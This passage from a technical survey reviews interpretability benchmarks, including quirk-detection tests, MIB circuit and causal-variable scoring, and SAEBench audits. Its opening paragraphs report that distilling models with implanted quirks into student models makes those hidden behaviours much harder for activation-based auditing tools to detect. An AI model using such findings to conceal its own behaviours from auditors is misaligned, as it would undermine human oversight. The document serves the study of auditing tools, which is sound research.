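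Adding unrelated data did not reduce detectability as consistently as Minder and colleagues had found. Szablewski and colleagues made eight comparisons using activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The quirk became harder to detect in two comparisons and easier in two, with little change in the other four. The results may differ partly because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk constant. In the earlier experiments, the extra data also weakened what the models had learned, which could explain some of the drop in detectability.

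Distillation was a more reliable way to make quirks harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues used each trained model as a teacher to answer prompts related to its quirk, then trained a different base model, the student, on those answers. This produced 96 further models, including some whose teachers had only been prompted to show the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in students of trained teachers. For students of DPO-trained teachers, the figure was 5.6%. This may be because the original training data has an unnatural style that is easy to detect, while a student learns only from its teacher's more ordinary answers.

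Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include models trained in many different ways and on several base models, and advise against treating a single model's result as meaningful on its own. They also recommend matching models by how often they show their quirks and reporting those rates. Because integrated training takes a lot of compute and requires the original training data, they suggest students of DPO-trained teachers as a hard test that takes less compute.

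Two models that show a quirk equally often can still behave differently. In a post about the first version of *The Model Organism Lottery*, the researchers suspected that their training methods produced behavioural differences that this rate did not capture. Some of the variation in how easily the quirks were detected may therefore come from the behaviour rather than from how the models learned it. The quirks were also harmless and the models were small, so the results may not hold for behaviour such as deception in larger models.

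These findings also limit what Pando can show, because all its models come from one base model and one kind of fine-tuning. Its ranking of tools was similar across three scenarios and three input formats, but a different base model or training method might change it. Distillation would probably be less useful for checking Pando than for checking the quirks. A model that gives no reasons outputs only "yes" or "no", and these answers are almost identical to its training labels, so a student model would learn from nearly the same data.

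## Circuits and causal variables in pretrained language models: MIB

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), uses experiments to evaluate explanations of language models when there is no known mechanism to compare them against. Researchers submit either a circuit or the location of a variable inside the model. The benchmark's code then intervenes on the model and measures whether the output changes as the submission implies.

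The circuit track ranks methods that find the components and connections a model needs for a task. The causal variable track ranks methods that find where a model stores an intermediate quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition.

### Tasks, models and paired inputs

Both tracks use the same four tasks:

- Indirect object identification (IOI) asks for the next word in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is Mary.
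- Arithmetic consists of additions and subtractions with numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple choice asks for the colour of an object that the prompt has just described, with four options.
- ARC consists of school science questions with four options, in an easy and a challenging set.

Researchers had already studied the first two in detail. MIB adds the others because nobody had tuned methods on them. The causal variable track also includes RAVEL, a set of prompts about the country, continent and language of cities.

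MIB uses four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Explaining how a model does a task makes little sense if the model can't do the task, so MIB uses GPT-2 small only for IOI. This leaves 12 combinations of model and task in the circuit track.

Each input has a fixed counterfactual, a second input that supplies the replacement activations for every intervention. For a multiple-choice question, the counterfactual might have the same options in a different order. The choice of counterfactual partly determines what a circuit explains. For example, if the counterfactual of an IOI sentence replaces one name with a random one, the circuit only has to explain why the model prefers "Mary" to a random name, which is narrower than explaining how it produces "Mary". Fixing the counterfactuals ensures that all methods are used to answer the same question.

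Researchers upload their circuits or variable locations to a public leaderboard, which computes final scores on a private test set. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that are absent from the public data. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that dataset sizes vary greatly by task. IOI has 10,000 training examples and 1,000 private test examples, while multiple choice has 110 and 50.

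Researchers have a more detailed hypothesis for IOI than for any other task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect that John appears twice, and "S-inhibition" heads use this to steer later heads away from John. "Name mover" heads then copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output. "Negative name movers" make the names they attend to less likely. "Backup name movers" take over the copying if someone ablates the main name movers. MIB does not score methods against this circuit.

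### Two scores for a series of circuits

The circuit track measures how strongly a model prefers the right answer to the one that would be right for the partner input. This margin, m, is the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Faithfulness compares the margin of a circuit C with that of the full model N:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

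Here ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component takes its value from the partner input. Suppose the margin for Mary over the other name is 4 in the full model and −4 in the empty circuit. A circuit with a margin of 2 then has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. If a circuit leaves out the negative name movers, its margin might rise to 6, which gives a faithfulness of 1.25.

A method usually ranks all the edges, so researchers can cut the ranking off at any size. The benchmark tests ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the results with two areas:

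CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

where Cₖ is the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far the circuits are from behaving like the full model, so 0 is best. *MIB* recommends CMD for explaining everything a model does on a task, including the parts that make it worse.

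The two can disagree sharply. The table shows three invented methods:

| Method | f at 10% of edges or fewer | f at 20% | f at 50% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.05 | 1.35 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Method A matches the model exactly with a thousandth of its edges. Method B recovers none of the model's performance with a tenth of the edges and exceeds it with more, yet its CPR is twice Method A's. Method C behaves roughly like a random ranking, which had a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75 in the shared task.

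*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) identifies both problems behind B's high score. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so a large excess at one size can offset failures at others. Although the ten sizes are closely spaced at the small end, sizes below 10% account for only a tenth of the area, so the area depends mostly on large circuits.

### Natural tasks compared with a known circuit

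Nobody knows the best possible CPR or CMD for an ordinary model. *MIB* therefore includes a fifth model, trained as in InterpBench to contain a known circuit for IOI, and reports AUROC over that model's edges.

The next table compares results on GPT-2 small with results on the known circuit. Exact edge patching changes one edge at a time to measure the effects that attribution patching only estimates. The figures for exact patching come from *MIB*, and the rest come from Arad and colleagues.

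| Method | Replacement values | CMD on GPT-2 (0 is best) | AUROC on the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | Partner input | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | Partner input | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching | Average | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching | Learned constant | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, between inputs | Partner input | 0.03 | 0.71 |
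| Integrated gradients, between activations | Partner input | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Random ranking | None | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Exact edge patching scored close to the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit, with an AUROC of 0.28. Reversing its ranking would have raised the AUROC to 0.72, about as good as attribution patching.

The best replacement values also differ between the two models. On GPT-2, methods that used the partner input had a tenth of the CMD of methods that used averages or constants. On the known circuit, plain attribution patching did slightly worse with the partner input than with the alternatives. One likely reason is that the benchmark measures CMD by inserting values from the partner input, so it favours methods that chose their edges using the same kind of values.

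Results from a single small network are not enough to reject exact patching. The random ranking scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, which suggests that chance has some effect on the scores. ACDC, which also makes each change and measures the result, did best across the 16 networks Gupta and colleagues tested. But the comparison shows that a method can have an almost perfect CMD on one model and fail to identify the known circuit for the same task in another. Integrated gradients between activations was the only method in the table that did well on both models.

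### Better scores and overshooting

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task invited researchers to improve on these baselines. Three teams submitted eight circuit methods, mostly for a few of the 12 combinations. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the edge scores of four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients between inputs. Nikankin and colleagues dropped edges whose effect changed sign when the training data was resampled. Their CMD was 0.02 on GPT-2, where the baselines had left little room for improvement, but 0.45 on multiple choice with Llama, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients between inputs. Arad and colleagues concluded that no method was the clear winner, because the best one depended on the score.

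A method's CPR and CMD may be computed on different circuits. For the same series of circuits, CMD is at least CPR − 1, because any area above 1 counts towards both. Integrated gradients between inputs has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2, so the two scores must come from different series. Presumably one series keeps the edges that help most, and the other keeps those with the strongest effects in either direction.

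In September 2026, a new method called Matryoshka Attribution took first place on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns a score for each component by gradient descent. Each training step picks a random circuit size, blends the activations of low-scoring components with their values on the partner input, and then adjusts the scores to widen the margin for the right answer. Because the circuit size keeps changing, the method learns one ranking of components that works at many sizes.

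A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits on average favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, as one would expect from training that maximises the margin. The CMD of the same circuits would have to be at least 4.6. Arora and colleagues also propose compactness, which measures how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. Strengthening a preference that is already correct does not raise a circuit's compactness score.

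The ranking reversed when *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared the released Matryoshka circuits with circuits from its own method, JuntaLearner, using whole components instead of single edges. Matryoshka had the higher CPR, but mostly because it overshot. Summed over the 12 combinations, 1 − CMD was 9.1 out of 12 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka, which correspond to average CMDs of 0.24 and 0.92. However, Matryoshka recovered the model's behaviour with smaller circuits, so it also did better on a measure that ignores overshoot and emphasises small sizes.

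### Backup heads and single ablations

The backup name movers in GPT-2 show why ranking components one at a time can mislead. Ablating the main name movers hardly changes the output because the backups take over. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to two children throwing stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone breaks it, but without her throw, Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

In ordinary ablation, the main name movers had an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the ablations while holding randomly chosen later components at their normal values so that these could not compensate. The effect of the main name movers rose to 1.16, and that of the backups fell to 0.60. JuntaLearner uses the same idea on a larger scale. It ablates sets of heads together, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones, and learns which heads belong in the sets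 with the greatest effect.

Backups also mean that a circuit can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. Faithfulness tests sufficiency by ablating everything outside the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add a necessity score, "kill", which measures how much ablating the circuit itself reduces performance. Their "net" score subtracts the average damage to other tasks from kill. On Qwen3-1.7B, one version of integrated gradients matched the best methods on necessity for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three, because removing its circuits damaged other tasks more, on average, than the intended one.

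Each method tended to do better on the score closest to its training objective. Matryoshka trains by altering everything outside the circuit, and JuntaLearner trains by ablating the circuit. Across 15 combinations of models and tasks, Matryoshka did better than the default version of JuntaLearner on faithfulness in eight, but JuntaLearner did better on necessity in 12 and on net score in 13.

### Circuits that leave out the mistakes

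A circuit can have high average faithfulness and still differ from the model on some inputs. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often circuits gave the same answer as the model, separately for the model's correct answers and its errors. With averages as replacements, the 26-head circuit for IOI had a faithfulness of 0.956. It agreed with GPT-2 on 99.5% of the prompts that GPT-2 got right, but on only 15.2% of those that GPT-2 got wrong. Circuits found by three automatic methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors.

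Errors have little influence on an average because they are rare. GPT-2 made 225 errors in one test set of 26,000 prompts, so a program that always gave the right name would agree with it 99.1% of the time. Giving errors half the total weight when searching for a circuit with ACDC raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered its agreement with GPT-2 on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

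Zhang and colleagues had better results by extending the 26-head circuit with 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence, chosen to reproduce GPT-2's errors. On new prompts, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had explained how GPT-2 succeeds but left out much of what causes its errors. In one case, the added heads changed the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers, and the circuit then gave GPT-2's wrong answer, Courtney, instead of the correct answer, Sara.

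Some of the gap arises because models tend to make errors on close calls, where a small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close. For Llama on the challenging science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges agreed with 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the close correct answers. On IOI, however, the gap remained when errors were compared with equally close correct answers.

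### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, then asked in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether faithfulness can be used to choose between two circuits with the same number of components. They held size equal because a larger circuit might preserve more behaviour simply by keeping more of the network. They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks for which researchers had proposed circuits: IOI, choosing a later year, completing Python documentation and forming acronyms.

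Each circuit received two scores on separate sets of 100 prompts. Faithfulness, F, was the negative KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the model's. Behaviour, Q, was usually the share of prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the model. (For the year task, it was the share of answers that were later years.) Geng and colleagues call a pair of circuits misranked if

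Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

where B is the better circuit by behaviour and W is the worse one.

They first tested faithfulness without using a method for finding circuits. They took a reference circuit, removed some of its components and added the same number from outside it, changing anything from a single component to three quarters of the circuit. Ranking these altered circuits by faithfulness put 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs in the wrong order on the four pretrained tasks when replacement activations came from other prompts. When the replacements were zeros, the error rate on the year task rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and in the misranked pairs the circuit ranked higher did about 26 percentage points worse on average.

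They then compared circuits that four automatic methods had found for the pretrained tasks. These results again use activations from other prompts:

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in Q from choosing the worse circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 2.0 points |
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.1 points |

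The problem was more common in pretrained models than in networks with known circuits. Combining the four methods gives these rates:

| Replacement values | Pretrained models | InterpBench models |
|---|---|---|
| From other prompts | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Averages | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Testing scores only on InterpBench models would therefore have made faithfulness look more reliable than it was on the pretrained models' tasks. The two groups of models also differ in their tasks and circuits, so the gap may not come from pretraining alone.

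Most of the losses in the table of four methods are small. Each of the 100 test prompts was run with replacements from three other prompts, so a one-point loss means three changed answers out of 300. Some of these misrankings may be due to which prompts happened to be in each set. But among the altered circuits for pretrained tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs involved a loss of at least five points, even with replacements from other prompts.

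The two scores can also disagree for a harmless reason. Suppose the model gives Mary a probability of 51% and John 49%. One circuit gives 49% and 51%, which changes the answer but has a KL divergence of only 0.0008. Another gives 90% and 10%, which keeps the answer but has a divergence of 0.49. The circuit with the wrong answer gets the better faithfulness score, and for many purposes that seems right. However, changing the formula did not remove the problem, since two measures based on the margin between right and wrong answers misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of pairs on the pretrained tasks.

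### Restoring the surrounding signals

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking partly to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the network, but an evaluation replaces those signals. One circuit may then score higher than another because the replacements disrupt it less.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least 0.5 points. They left the circuits unchanged and restored some of the signals outside them to their values in the intact model. If faithfulness then ranked the better circuit higher, they checked whether restoring the same signals also worked on the second set of prompts. This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough, typically those entering a single component.

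The outside signals affected which circuit scored higher in these cases. But the search could try up to 50 restorations for each pair, which makes it easier to find one that reverses a close ranking, even with the check on new prompts. Geng and colleagues also warn that the restored signals may give a circuit information it could not compute itself, so they don't propose restoration as a way to score circuits.

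They judge which circuit is better by Q, which also measures behaviour under ablation, replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. When faithfulness uses averages or zeros instead, misranking partly measures disagreement between two kinds of ablation. The InterpBench results show that Q can rank a different circuit above the one built into the network, so a higher Q does not identify the mechanism. On all ten models, circuits found by attribution patching with integrated gradients matched or exceeded the known circuit's Q on average. On one model they scored 100%, compared with 97.8% for the known circuit.

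### Locating a variable with distributed alignment search

The causal variable track tests more specific claims about where a model stores a given variable from an algorithm for the task. A researcher starts with the algorithm and proposes a location for the variable, and the benchmark scores the proposal by its interchange intervention accuracy.

An algorithm can add two-digit numbers as people do on paper, with a carry variable that is 1 when the ones digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If the algorithm computes 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and the answer is 32 instead of 42. A researcher who has found the carry in a language model should be able to make the same swap there and get 32.

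A variable rarely has a neuron to itself, so most methods first transform the activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a set of directions at right angles to one another and swaps only the part of the activations that lies along them:

h′ = h₁ + QQᵀ(h₂ − h₁)

Here h₁ is the activation vector on the original input, h₂ is the vector on the other input, and the columns of Q are the learned directions, each of length 1. Training adjusts Q until swaps in the model have the same effect as swaps in the algorithm.

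For example, suppose the variable lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (1, 2) on the original input and (3, 1) on the other input. Their positions along this direction are 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The swap moves the original activation by the difference, 0.4, along the direction, which gives (1.24, 2.32). The component at right angles to the direction stays the same. Swapping individual neurons could not make this change, because it would also disturb whatever else the two neurons represent.

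### What the methods found

The table, with figures from Arad and colleagues, shows the percentage of swaps in Llama-3.1 8B that had the intended effect, averaged over layers. For neurons and SAE units, the choice of which ones to exchange was learned from the same kind of swaps.

| What the intervention swaps | Continent of a city | Country of a city | Position of the right option | Letter of the right option | Carry |
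|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 75 | 58 | 77 | 94 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 68 | 53 | 66 | 86 | 47 |
| Selected SAE units | 64 | 50 | 58 | 80 | 38 |
| Selected principal components | 62 | 48 | 53 | 65 | 37 |
| The whole activation vector | 53 | 47 | 46 | 77 | 35 |

DAS did best on every variable. SAE units did no better than ordinary neurons, and the only exception *MIB* reports is the continent variable in Gemma-2. SAE results also varied widely between tasks. Both neurons and SAE units went through a supervised selection step, so the lack of labels in SAE training doesn't explain why SAE units did no better than neurons at that step.

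A high score in one layer can be misleading. In the best layer, swapping Llama's whole activation vector transferred the letter of the right option 100% of the time. The swap moves everything at that position, so it requires no knowledge of how the model represents the letter. Variables such as the carry in addition are harder to transfer, because the rest of the sum must stay the same.

### Why the carry scores are hard to interpret

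DAS scored 54% for the carry in Llama and 31% in Gemma-2, and at most 65% and 35% in the best layers. The models may compute a carry that DAS can't isolate, perhaps because it is spread over several positions or does not lie along fixed directions. Or they may add numbers without a carry. Nikankin and colleagues have argued that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics. A method that correctly found no carry in such a model would get a low score.

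The choice of inputs can also make a carry appear where there is none. *MIB* found an apparent carry signal that failed when the second sum was random. Suppose a component holds the tens digit of the final answer and the model has no carry variable at all. The two possibilities predict the following answers when the original sum is 17 + 25:

| Second sum | Answer after swapping the carry | Answer after swapping the tens digit |
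|---|---|---|
| 17 + 22 = 39 | 32 | 32 |
| 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 | 72 |

The component wrongly passes the test for a carry if the second sum differs from the original only in its ones digits, but testing with an unrelated sum reveals the mistake.

In the 2025 shared task, one team tried to improve on DAS with nonlinear transformations. In Llama, the simpler version of its method raised the score for a city's country from 58% to 70% and for the continent from 75% to 84%. It scored 53% for the carry, one point below DAS. A more flexible version, which added a small neural network during training, did about as well as the simpler one on most variables, but the team did not submit a carry result for it.

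Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible transformations can appear to find almost any variable, including some that the model doesn't have. For example, if a layer stores the digits of both numbers, a sufficiently flexible transformation could itself compute whether the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and then change the activations to produce the intended answer. It could score well on the carry even if Llama never computes one.

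## Scoring sparse autoencoders on language models: SAEBench

In MIB, SAE units did no better than ordinary neurons at locating a few proposed variables. But an SAE for a language model can have tens of thousands of units, and nobody has a list of the features they should match. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares SAEs using eight substitute scores, each measuring something an SAE should do well if its units match real features.

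One score measures reconstruction. It compares the language model's prediction loss when a layer's activations are intact, rebuilt by the SAE, or set to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with rebuilt activations) / (loss with zeros − loss with intact activations)

If the loss is 10 with activations set to zero, 2.4 with reconstructed activations and 2 with the original ones, the SAE recovers (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2) = 95% of the loss. Karvonen and colleagues consider good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient. An SAE with unlimited units could reserve one for every possible activation vector and reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active unit, but this would not help explain the activations.

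SAEBench reports on more than 200 SAEs of seven types, all trained for the paper, and focuses on those for Gemma-2-2B. With 40 to 200 active units, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight scores, although TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed the activations better. Two of the eight scores are narrow. One measures feature absorption, and the other measures how well an SAE can help remove knowledge of dangerous biology from a model. The other six are reconstruction and five more general measures of quality.

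### What each score rewards

Sparse probing measures how well an SAE concentrates a concept in very few units. For a concept such as "this text is in French", the benchmark finds the unit whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept. It then trains a classifier on that unit alone and measures the classifier's accuracy on new texts. The original version has 35 such tasks from five datasets. A later version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets collected for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

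Spurious correlation removal (SCR) rewards an SAE for keeping two concepts in separate units. The benchmark trains a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, but all the professors in the training data are men and all the nurses are women, so the classifier also learns to use gender. The benchmark then ablates the units most strongly associated with gender and tests the classifier on balanced data:

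SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If ablation raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, and an unbiased classifier reaches 90%, SCR is 12/30 = 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this idea to several classes. The benchmark trains a probe for each of five professions, then ablates the units that matter most for one of them:

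TPP = drop in accuracy for the intended probe − average drop for the other probes

If ablating the "dentist" units costs the dentist probe 20 percentage points and the other probes 2 points on average, TPP is 0.18.

Automated interpretation gives higher scores to units whose activity fits a short description. As in Heap and colleagues' tests, a language model describes the text that activates a unit. A language model acting as a judge then uses the description to predict which of 14 other texts activate the unit. Four of these texts do, and the other ten are chosen at random. If none of the random texts activates the unit, a judge that always answers "no" scores 10/14, or about 0.71, so a score of 0.8 is only about 0.09 above that baseline.

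RAVEL, which Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced as a separate benchmark, tests whether researchers can change one fact about a person or place without changing others. While the language model processes "Paris", the benchmark gives selected SAE units the values they take on "Tokyo". If those units hold the country and nothing else, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score is

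disentanglement = (cause + isolation) / 2

where cause is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute, and isolation is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. A swap with no effect at all has a cause of 0 and an isolation of 1, so it scores 0.5.

When Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on new entities, an SAE whose units they had chosen with a linear classifier scored 0.49, and the best supervised method scored 0.60. SAEBench instead learns which units to swap from labelled examples of successful swaps, and its SAEs often score around 0.7. A supervised method that doesn't use an SAE scored 0.87 in the same setting.

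### Repeated runs on one SAE

Chanin, who had worked on both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, audited these five scores and the sae-probes version of sparse probing. The simplest check was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any variation was noise.

The standard deviation s of the five results shows how far apart two SAEs must score, in one run each, before the difference is reliable at the 95% level:

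smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The factor 2.776 is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. The table shows results for an SAE with about 65,000 units on Gemma-2-2B:

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one unit | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
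| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one unit | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten units ablated | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, ten units ablated | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

Chanin treats ablating 10 units as standard for SCR and TPP, although SAEBench's main results use 20. With 10 units ablated, another SAE would need more than twice this SAE's TPP for a single run to show that it was better.

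### Progress during training

Chanin also tracked the scores of two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs while they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Scores rose on automated interpretation, RAVEL disentanglement and both versions of sparse probing. SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs when 500 units were ablated. With ten units ablated, TPP rose slightly, but SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs.

The test assumes that features improve with training, which may not always be true. On SynthSAEBench, for example, changes that improved reconstruction sometimes made the features worse. But the other scores rose on the same SAEs, so the problem is more likely with SCR and TPP.

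Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these. Chanin therefore trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE, with three random seeds for each. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the versions. Four were basic measures, mostly of reconstruction, and the others were RAVEL disentanglement and sae-probes with one or five units. On each of three other measures, SCR and TPP with ten units and ordinary sparse probing with one, a different version scored best for every seed. Random choice would also produce three different winners 38% of the time, so that result alone proves little, but a researcher who trained each version once and used one of these measures would have found a different winner depending on the seed.

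The measures also ranked the SAEs differently. The average correlation between two measures' rankings was 0.44 across the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and 0.08 across the four similar versions.

### Correlation with known features

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. In some probing tasks, the probe predicts whether a single feature, such as feature 1,347, is active. In others, it predicts a combination, such as whether features 17 and 1,098 are both active, because a human concept may not correspond to a single feature.

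The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the SAEs matched their ranking by the true measures. MCC measures how accurate an SAE's directions are, and F1 measures how accurately its units fire. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Score | Units used or ablated | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
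|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracked MCC fairly well but F1 less well, partly because a probe can set its own threshold and so exclude a unit's weak false alarms. Chanin counts a score as successful if it tracks either measure, which is a lenient standard. Sparse probing also has trouble separating good SAEs from better ones. With 16 units, probes on almost every SAE were more than 99% accurate on single features, while the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

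TPP had essentially no correlation with MCC at its standard setting. On three variants of the synthetic data, the correlation was between 0.65 and 0.77. Those figures include a perfect SAE and three deliberately damaged ones, which should be easy to rank, but including them on the standard data raises the correlation only to 0.18. TPP's failure may therefore depend partly on the standard data.

With ten units ablated, the perfect SAE, whose directions and activations are exactly those of the 4,096 most common features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. SCR looks acceptable at this setting only when the perfect SAE is left out. A likely reason for the low score is that a perfect SAE needs only one or two units for the unwanted concept, so ablating ten also removes information that the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads the concept over ten units would not lose that information.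 This would also explain why the correlation becomes negative when hundreds of units are ablated.

These results weaken SAEBench's case for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP were two of the five scores on which these SAEs did best. The other three were sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption. Chanin did not audit the absorption score, which measures one specific fault.

Agreement with the truth on synthetic data doesn't prove that a score works on a language model. As a control, Chanin also tested sparse probing on features too rare to have a unit of their own, where the score should depend little on the SAE's quality. On the standard data, the score's correlation with MCC was 0.23, as hoped. It rose to 0.73 when features fired 1.5 times as often, and to 0.67 when their strengths varied more. Nobody knows which of these settings is closest to a language model.

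### Why another synthetic test looked so much worse

BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features in the synthetic data that Korznikov and colleagues built, though they captured about 71% of the variance. On SynthSAEBench, the same three types reached an MCC of at least 0.75. Much of this gap comes from differences in how the two tests are set up.

The recovery rate is the share of all 3,200 features that an SAE recovers, while MCC ignores features without a unit. On SynthSAEBench, even a perfect SAE of the recommended size would have a recovery rate of only 4,096/16,384 = 25%.

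Many features in the Korznikov data are also extremely rare. Half fire on fewer than 0.045% of samples, so they are rarer than any feature in SynthSAEBench. Feature frequencies range from 6.3% down to about 0.0003%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 9% of features account for about 60% of all firings, so an SAE can capture much of the variance by learning only those.

The features are more crowded too. About 20 are active at once in 100 dimensions, compared with 34 in 768 dimensions on SynthSAEBench. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n. If k features are active at equal strength, reading one of them by measuring how far the activations point in its direction therefore picks up noise of about

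√((k − 1)/n)

relative to the feature's own strength. This is 44% for the Korznikov data and 21% for SynthSAEBench.

Rarity and crowding can't fully explain the low recovery, however. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9%. The activations therefore contained enough information to find the features, but most types of SAE failed to use it. They suggest that TopK's strict limit on active units leaves less room for alternative solutions. Training settings probably matter too, since Matryoshka SAEs also did badly when the same team trained them on SynthSAEBench. The 7 to 9% figure describes particular SAEs on unusually hard data, and is not an estimate of the share of features that SAEs find in language models.

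### Damaged SAEs

Automated interpretation needs text and RAVEL needs a language model to intervene on, so neither has a synthetic counterpart. Researchers can still damage an SAE and check whether its scores fall. Chanin did this in two ways with an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One version had a shuffled decoder, so that each unit fired as before but wrote another unit's direction. The other had random weights throughout and the same average number of active units. (The tests used less data than the earlier ones, so the scores for the intact SAE are not comparable with those above.)

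| Score | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five units | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five units | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten units | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten units | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder made no real difference to the sparse probing and automated interpretation scores, because both depend only on when units fire. An SAE could therefore have entirely wrong decoder directions and still do well on both. All six scores fell for the random SAE, and its automated interpretation score was about what a judge would get by always answering "no".

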